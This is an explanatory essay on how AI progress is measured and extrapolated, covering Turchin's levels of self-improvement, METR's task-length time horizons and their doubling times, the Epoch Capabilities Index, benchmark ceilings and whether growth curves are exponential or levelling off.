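In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) combined parts and architecture in one scheme. An AI can improve its hardware, for example by getting more chips, and its learning, by collecting data or practising against a copy of itself. It can improve its code, through anything from fixing bugs to replacing its main method of thinking, and change its goals, such as by choosing better subgoals. Turchin counted about 30 sublevels in all.

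Returns diminish at each level. A chess program has to examine about three times as many positions to look one move further ahead, and its playing strength rises more slowly than its search depth. But Turchin cites chess results in which the gains from more processors and from faster ones multiplied. If gains multiplied across all 30 sublevels, just one doubling from each would give a combined gain of 2³⁰, or more than a billion, even if the AI never used one improvement to find the next.

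Both numbers are guesses, and the multiplication assumes that the gains are independent. Newer experiments suggest that they often aren't. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. In doublings, the measured gain was about two thirds of the predicted one. The same ratio would cut Turchin's 30 doublings to 20, and his billion to about a million. Similarly, multiplying Patel and Han's gains from data and models gives 44, but the yearly rate they report for both together amounts to only about 15-fold over six years.

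A million-fold improvement would still be enormous, but progress would then end without further inventions, because each level in this cautious version of the scheme gives only one doubling. If one doubling came every six months, progress would look exponential for ten years and then stop.

### One-time gains and changes of slope

A one-time gain raises an exponential trend without changing its doubling time. If ability doubles every six months, a single fourfold gain equals two doublings, so every later milestone arrives one year earlier. In general, a gain by a factor of g brings later milestones forward by D × log₂ g, where D is the doubling time. A lasting increase in the rate of progress shortens D.

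The next table compares a single fourfold gain with a cut in the doubling time from six months to five.

| Years | Original trend | One fourfold gain at the start | Doubling every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 4.2 million | 16.8 million |

The one-time gain stays ahead for five years before the faster trend overtakes it. The two are also easy to confuse while they are happening. If a fourfold gain takes a year to spread through the field, ability rises sixteenfold that year instead of fourfold, and the doubling time seems to have fallen to three months. Anyone who measured only that year might conclude that progress had permanently sped up.

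Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them was worth a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Part of such a gain can come from moving computing power into a new kind of training, such as reinforcement learning. The computing power used for the new training can grow very quickly while it is a small share of the total, but not once it is most of the total. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) therefore warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had scaled up to use the available computing power.

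A single invention can also change the rate of progress. The transformer seems to have done so, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power. As long as developers keep increasing computing power exponentially, the advantage grows exponentially even if nobody invents anything else, but it would stop growing if computing power did. Most of the smaller changes gave about the same gain at every scale, so each was a one-time improvement.

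The measured rate of progress depends on which older design the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows exponentially relative to LSTMs, by about 63% a year, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, which by that measure means no algorithmic progress over the series.

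A series of one-time gains can also look like a smooth exponential. If ability quadruples every January and stays flat for the rest of the year, anyone who measures it once a year sees 1, 4, 16 and 64, just as if it had doubled every six months. Growth also looks smoother when the gains are smaller and more frequent. Suppose inventions arrive at random and bring ten doublings in five years on average. If each is worth two doublings, the total typically varies by about 4.5 doublings either way. If each is worth a tenth of a doubling, or about 7%, the total typically varies by only one.

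For progress to stay exponential, inventions have to keep coming at the same pace, and each has to improve ability by about the same percentage. If they become rarer or the improvements get smaller, progress will be slower than exponential.

Smooth progress in the past fits Hanson's view well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where algorithms mostly improved in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. But one large invention, such as the transformer, can also produce smooth progress if its benefits arrive gradually as computing power grows. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore consistent with either many small inventions or one large one.

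### Does further progress need a new architecture?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if small refinements contributed so little between 2012 and 2023, future gains may depend on another change as large as the transformer. Hanson thinks new architectures are necessary. In *AI Architecture*, a later blog post, he calls language models impressive but doubts that more hardware and data alone would turn them into AI with broadly human-level abilities. He expects the missing innovations to arrive at roughly the historical pace, with the usual mixture of small and large steps.

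The amount of data models need is another reason to want a new architecture. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that the number of examples a model needs to become competent in a new field has fallen much in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly given models wider and better data. If so, each new profession may need its own large collection of examples, and progress would depend on many separate efforts even if every model had the same architecture.

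On the other hand, models have kept improving without a successor to the transformer. Epoch AI notes that they became more capable over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. In Patel and Han's experiments, the gain from data was about 50% a year, although they warn that selecting better text from a fixed supply can't continue forever. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow progress but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

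Whether an architecture counts as new is also a matter of degree, because developers can keep replacing parts of the transformer for years without announcing a successor. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, attributes most past gains to data but describes larger design changes than before in models from DeepSeek and Google.

Much depends on how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. If learning to program also makes a model better at law and accounting, the present architecture could support much more progress. If it doesn't, developers will need either a separate effort for each field or a design that learns from far fewer examples. Progress so far shows that the transformer had room to improve, but it doesn't show how much room is left.

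A better architecture could already exist without anyone having recognised it. The transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with scale, so, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, some other design might do worse than current ones at small scale and better at large scale. Finding out would take an expensive training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that if sudden leaps in algorithms work only at large scale, their full benefit has to wait until there is enough computing power to use them.

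## What do measurements of task length show?

Gains should show up in what the best models can do, whether they come from a new architecture or from many better modules. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task.

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer step by step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures task length on the grounds that agents often have the knowledge and skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks are harder for them, and length is a reasonable measure of difficulty.

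### From stopwatch to time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them on a set of tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.

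Each model then attempts the same tasks, several times per task (eight in the first study), using software that lets it run programs and see the results. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a person achieves.

Next, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results to describe how success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the S-curve of growth, but it tracks success against task length rather than calendar time. The formula is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Kwa and colleagues write the same formula with logarithms, as p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever β is.

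Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at each of five task lengths, with these invented results:

| Task length for people | Successes out of 60 | Observed success rate | Fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 45 | 75% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 44 | 73% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 31 | 52% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 18 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 20% |

The best fit is h = 1 hour and β = 1. The curve crosses 50% at one hour and 80% at 15 minutes, so those are the two time horizons. The horizon for a success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). For 99%, this gives about 36 seconds, far below the shortest task in the table, so the figure would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

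The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis.

### A doubling every seven months

The first study used 170 tasks in three groups. Sixty-six were single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, people took nine minutes to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script to convert data from one format to another. The remaining seven were machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

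Kwa and colleagues tested 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, in about six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The line had an R-squared of 0.98, so release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This shows that growth was roughly exponential, but it is a poor test of whether the doubling time stayed the same. If the doubling time had halved midway through the period, a straight line through evenly spaced points would still have had an R-squared of about 0.97. Comparing the fit of different curves is more useful. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,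 an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The researchers trusted the slope of the trend line more than any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models, so an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon together, moving the line up without making it steeper.

Extending the long-run trend gave a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029. But o3 was already above that trend, and extending the trend from 2024 and early 2025 alone gave a date of 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models.

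### The trend speeds up and the tasks run out

Later models mostly confirmed the faster trend. These are some of METR's estimates, from two versions of its task set:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
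| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and within weeks she thought this was much too low. But she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the model had succeeded at almost all the tasks in the test. When that happens, the few tasks a model fails determine where the curve crosses 50%.

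METR had expected its tasks to become too easy. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) explained in its February progress report. In January, METR (2026) had already moved to a larger task set and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. The larger set soon proved too easy as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

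The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and reports on public models' ability to do tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones, including tests of judgement, on which models are weaker. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, so the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

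The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the cost of paying people to attempt the tasks. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task, which would mean 668 hours of paid work for a task that takes one working month. Four such tasks would take more time than all the human attempts in the first study, which came to 2,529 hours. Some people would also fail, and their times wouldn't count.

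### Is the horizon growing faster than exponentially?

Growth in task length is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and so far it has shrunk. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

A single change of pace could produce a sequence similar to this apparently steady decline. Suppose the doubling time was seven months until the middle of 2024 and 3.6 months after that. There would then be about two and a half doublings in 2024, giving an average doubling time of 4.8 months. Someone who calculated a figure for each year from 2023 to 2025 would get 7, 4.8 and 3.6 months, and might expect the next to be lower still, although the trend had changed only once.

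One plausible cause of a single change is that developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning around 2024. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of ability, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and this training works best. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and nearly all the older ones are scored automatically. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the extra speed may be temporary, as Redwood Research warned.

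A single model can't settle whether the trend has sped up. If the horizon had grown from o3's 110 minutes at the old rate, it would have reached about five hours by February 2026, compared with about 12.5 hours at the new rate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is close to the new rate's figure, but its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours and so only just excludes the old rate's figure. Most of the evidence for a faster trend comes from the whole series of models since 2024.

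It will be harder still to tell a steady doubling time of 3.6 months from a shrinking one. Starting from 12 hours, steady doubling gives a horizon of about 120 hours after one year and 1,200 after two. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon is about 170 hours after one year and 16,500 after two, and it becomes infinite after three. After one year, the second horizon is only 1.4 times the first, while the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. METR would need much better measurements of very long tasks to detect the difference before the second year.

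### How good are the human times?

The horizon can't be more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. In the first study, 21 tasks had no usable human times, so the researchers estimated their lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated 29% of the lengths in the later set of 228 tasks because timings were missing or invalid. Cotra notes that estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

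ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. METR's analysis treats each human time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. Accounting for uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failed attempt that lasted several hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

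The estimated doubling time changes little because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the present pace, a 2.3-fold error equals only about four months of progress.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but the tasks that experts estimated at 16 hours really take eight. Going from one hour to 16 looks like four doublings but is only three, so a true doubling time of 4.8 months would appear as 3.6. The real trend could also be faster than the measured one if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then take an ordinary professional longer than labelled. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

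Even if the time people need for each task were measured perfectly, each doubling might not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the successes and failures of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for them. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

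Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they rescaled their own estimates of ability to match METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's, so the flat stretch hasn't created the overall trend. But the chart's unit is human time. If 100-hour tasks are hardly harder for models than 30-hour tasks, the horizon could rise sharply while ability rises only a little. If they are much harder, it could stall while models keep improving. The data for shorter tasks can't rule out either possibility.

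How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people extremely long, but struggles with some simple problems in spatial reasoning or everyday physics that people solve quickly. Progress on those simple problems could be important but barely affect the horizon.

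### Common misreadings of the chart

The chart has spread far beyond the researchers who work with it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people repost it on social media and suggest, often explicitly, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Several misunderstandings make that conclusion easier to draw.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time that people need for the tasks, not the time that a model works on its own. METR explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Two models that succeed at the same tasks have the same horizon even if one takes ten minutes and the other five hours. The time horizon is therefore closer to a measure of level than of processing speed, although models face limits on how long they can run and how much text they can produce.

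Quantity of work alone doesn't lengthen the horizon either. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

It is also unsafe to hand a model tasks as long as its 50% horizon, because it fails about half of them. In the first study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of two to three hours. The choice of success rate makes little difference to the trend, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it will reach any given length roughly eight months after the 50% horizon does, at the current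 pace.

For many jobs, a 99% success rate would be more relevant, but METR doesn't report task lengths at that rate. Measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

Tasks of similar length also differ in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would help only with the mixed third. Across models, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this figure would be about 60% if a task's length were all that mattered.

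METR's task lengths also depend on who is timed. The people it hires come to each task without background knowledge, much like new employees. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real tasks from METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a 12-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who knows the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

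The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do 12-hour programming tasks might manage only tasks of a few minutes in some other job.

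## Does the shape of the curve depend on how ability is measured?

METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards when plotted on an ordinary axis, but the same models' scores on another widely used scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fall much closer to a straight line. The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The table shows ECI scores published by Epoch AI in September 2026 alongside METR's time horizons.

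| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 29 points while the horizon grew about 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings. The horizon thus doubled with roughly every four-point rise in the ECI, so linear growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The match isn't exact. Claude Opus 4.5 has the same ECI as GPT-5 but more than twice its horizon, probably in part because Claude models do better on software tests than their overall scores predict, and most of METR's tests involve software.

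### How the ECI turns many tests into one score

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. The method resembles one used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

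The method estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is σ(α × (C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Models that took several tests make it possible to compare models that have no tests in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. An old model takes only the easy test and scores 50%, while a new model takes only the hard test and also scores 50%. A third model takes both, scoring 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) is 73%, the third model is one unit above the old model and one unit below the new one, so the new model is two units above the old one.

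Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Scores rise much more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI.

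The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 1.81 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, whereas Epoch AI now sets their scores at 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage is meaningful, and a percentage growth rate wouldn't be either. We can use the ECI to compare the sizes of two gains, but not to say that one model is twice as able as another.

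### From steady points to exponential hours

Ho and colleagues also compared their ability scores with METR's horizons. The best fit was horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the ability score and the horizon is in minutes. o3's score of 2.51 gives a horizon of 108 minutes, close to METR's 110.

The ability of the best models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year. The exponent therefore grows by 3.69 × 0.55, or 2.03, each year, and the horizon grows by a factor of exp(2.03), or about 7.6. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.03, or about four months. A footnote in the paper gives the same calculation, though the main text gives about five months. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times of 5 to 3.4 months. The constant 4.58 affects the horizon's length at any date but not its doubling time.

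The fit for this conversion had an R-squared of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when Ho and colleagues predicted horizons from single benchmarks. But the conversion describes a pattern in the data, and that pattern could change for later models, especially if developers improve software skills much faster than other skills.

In the newest published trend, from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI of the best models had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that estimate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

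Later models may be scoring above this trend line. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The September trend projected 168 for that date, and 174 was the upper limit of its 90% prediction interval (164 to 174). The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI had changed its statistical method a few days earlier. One high score is also weak evidence of a steeper trend. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data without any, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

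If the ECI were to begin growing exponentially, horizons would grow faster than exponentially. When Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data, it noted that an exponential curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon means "double-exponential" growth in the horizon itself. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether progress is exponential, because one is thinking of ECI points and the other of the horizon in hours.

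### Scores that stop at 100

Many charts of AI progress show the percentage of a test that models get right, rather than points or hours. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, fitted exponential curves to four such charts in an essay. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a critical reply on Substack, objects that an exponential curve soon rises above 100%, the highest possible score.

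One of the charts showed GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts. Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the curve had already reached the ceiling and overestimated the score of each of the latest eight models. Mollick had acknowledged in a post on X that the improvement was technically "logistic", but the essay didn't mention this.

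The critic is right that these charts don't show exponential growth, but wrong to take them as evidence that AI's improvement is slowing, because a percentage score has to flatten near 100% even if ability keeps rising at the same pace. The next table shows the expected score if ability rises by 14 ECI points a year, calculated from ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points.

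| Years | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Horizon relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 130 | 4% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 137 | 15% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 144 | 43% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 151 | 76% | 18 |
| 2 | 158 | 93% | 49 |
| 2.5 | 165 | 98% | 128 |

The same progress appears as a straight line, an S-curve or an exponential, depending on how ability is measured. The S-curve levels off because the models are close to the test's maximum score, and it would level off sooner if ability were growing exponentially. We can therefore infer very little from its shape about whether the models are still improving.

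The early part of an S-curve can also mislead. While ability is far below a test's difficulty, σ(x) is close to eˣ, so steady gains in ability make the score grow almost exponentially. How fast the score grows depends on the test's slope. If ability rises 14 points a year, low scores double about every 2.8 months on ARC-AGI and every 7.4 months on WeirdML. Two people who each looked at only one of these tests could therefore disagree about the pace of AI progress, even though the difference comes from the tests.

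Scores near the ceiling also measure a model's ability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its simple model of the scores estimates an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 for a system that gets 50%, and 176 ± 4 for one that gets 95%. At the recent rate, 4 ECI points is more than three months of progress.

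### Ability has no natural unit

The ECI removes the ceiling, but it doesn't establish what counts as an equal step in ability. Suppose we know only that each of five yearly models is better than the one before. We could score them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and progress would look linear. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep the same order but look exponential, while 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.94 would seem to approach a limit of 2. If the scores measure only order, every scale that keeps the order is equally good, and whether progress looks exponential depends on which one we choose.

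Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain on its index should be equally "impressive" whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. But the equal steps come from the index's formula, which assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. Assuming a different shape would give somewhat different gaps between the models.

Even if the assumed shape is right, it doesn't rule out an exponential reading. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. The expected score σ(α × (C − D)) then equals 1 / (1 + (B/A)^α). Both versions predict the same score for every model on every test, so no test result could favour either. But when C rises in a straight line, A grows exponentially.

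The version with A and B becomes METR's formula when A is the model's horizon and B is the task's length. METR can report A in minutes because it timed people on the tasks. The ECI has no such outside measurement, so Epoch AI reports C. Much of the contrast between the two charts comes from METR reporting A while Epoch AI reports C.

The choice of tests may also distort the scale. Benchmark designers want to tell current models apart, so when reasoning models appeared, they had good reason to write tests that reward reasoning. If those tests separate recent models more sharply than the formula allows for, the ECI would seem to speed up even if progress in general had not. METR's task set also draws on different sets of tests, with very short tasks coming from one collection and most longer ones from another. Both measures show faster progress since 2024, but they may share a distortion, so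 their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated methods.

Even the order of the models can depend on the choice of tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index's general ranking with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry*. On software tests alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### Can one update outweigh all earlier progress?

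Time horizons avoid some of these problems because hours are a real unit with a real zero. But treating hours as amounts of ability leads to a strange result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, added about 7 more. If hours were amounts of ability, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5 combined.

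METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Each time a quantity doubles, it grows by as much as in all its earlier growth combined. If ability were proportional to the horizon, AI would now make as much progress every 3.6 months as in its whole previous history. Few people who use the models would say they are improving that fast.

On a logarithmic scale, the update looks much more ordinary. It amounted to about 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. On the ECI it added 5 points, compared with 24 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

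Horizons may also exaggerate differences in ability. People often need many times longer for a task that is only somewhat harder for them, because they have to learn new things, try several approaches and undo mistakes. METR's contractors, for example, took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its software, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as able. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, a model's horizon would grow exponentially even if the difficulty of the tasks it can handle rose only linearly.

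This is a good argument against treating the horizon as a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the horizon is a bad measure of task length. A company that wants to hand over a 12-hour task cares about the difference between a 5-hour and a 12-hour horizon, whether or not the model has become twice as intelligent.

### Scales that track something people care about

The best reply to the problem of units is to measure something that matters in its own right, rather than look for a general unit of ability. Task length, cost and error rate all have real units, so it makes sense to ask whether they change at a constant percentage rate.

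Task length has the most obvious appeal as a measure, because people are often paid by the hour. But doubling a model's horizon, the length of task it can complete, doesn't necessarily double its usefulness. Suppose a worker's hours divide evenly among ten ranges of task length: 1 to 2 minutes, 2 to 4 minutes and so on, up to 512 to 1,024 minutes. Each doubling of the horizon then brings another tenth of the job within the model's reach. If the horizon grew exponentially, the model's share of the job would rise linearly until it reached the whole job. If most of the hours went into the longest tasks instead, that share would stay small for most of the period and then rise quickly. The economic effect of the same growth in horizon therefore depends on how working hours are divided among tasks of different lengths.

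Cost has a different advantage, which is that stretching the ability scale doesn't change how quickly the price of a given score falls. We only need to recognise the same score at two dates. If the price halves every six months, it does so on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

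Likewise, Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. The estimate is very uncertain, because their results for different families of models ranged from almost no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

Falling prices show that existing abilities are getting cheaper, not that the best models are becoming more able. The cost of the best available result can rise at the same time. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* notes that on Pencil Puzzle Bench, another benchmark in Mollick's charts, the leading model, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, cost $8.08 per attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored zero, cost about a seventh of a cent. The critic suspects that better scores come more from higher spending than from better models, though this comparison alone can't show how much each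 contributes.

Progress near the top of an S-curve looks faster when measured by error rate. In the last half-year of the ARC-AGI example, the score rises by only 5 percentage points, from 93% to 98%, but errors fall from 6.6% to 1.6%. A company that pays someone to correct each mistake would pay about three quarters less. When ability is far above a test's difficulty, steady gains in ability cut the error rate by a nearly constant percentage each period, so the error rate falls almost exponentially even as the score levels off.

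Faulty questions usually stop the error rate on real tests from falling this far. Fewer errors also don't always bring a proportional benefit. A hospital that needs fewer than one mistake in 10,000 cases couldn't let the model work unsupervised whether its error rate was 6.6% or 1.6%.

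## Can the data tell exponential growth from a curve that levels off?

Ability may keep rising after a test score flattens, but nothing can grow by a constant percentage forever. Bacteria run out of food, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. At the current pace of about tenfold a year, a 12-hour time horizon would reach 12 trillion hours in twelve years, equal to about nine months of full-time work by everyone on Earth.

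Every exponential ends, and people often say so in reply to charts like METR's, but they disagree about what follows. In the discussion of *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong post, one commenter calls a growth model without an end inadequate, because people who see a curve that rises forever make foolish financial decisions. Another replies that an exponential is only a local model that describes the period the data cover, and that adding a plateau nobody has a basis for predicting would make it less accurate. That reply holds only if the data can't show where the plateau begins.

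### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that the data can distinguish exponential growth from a curve that levels off, and that the inflection point has already passed. They used METR's time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates these without using the models' release dates, so the method doesn't favour any particular shape of growth. METR had reported that S-curves fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models and estimated that the inflection point was on 6 June 2025.

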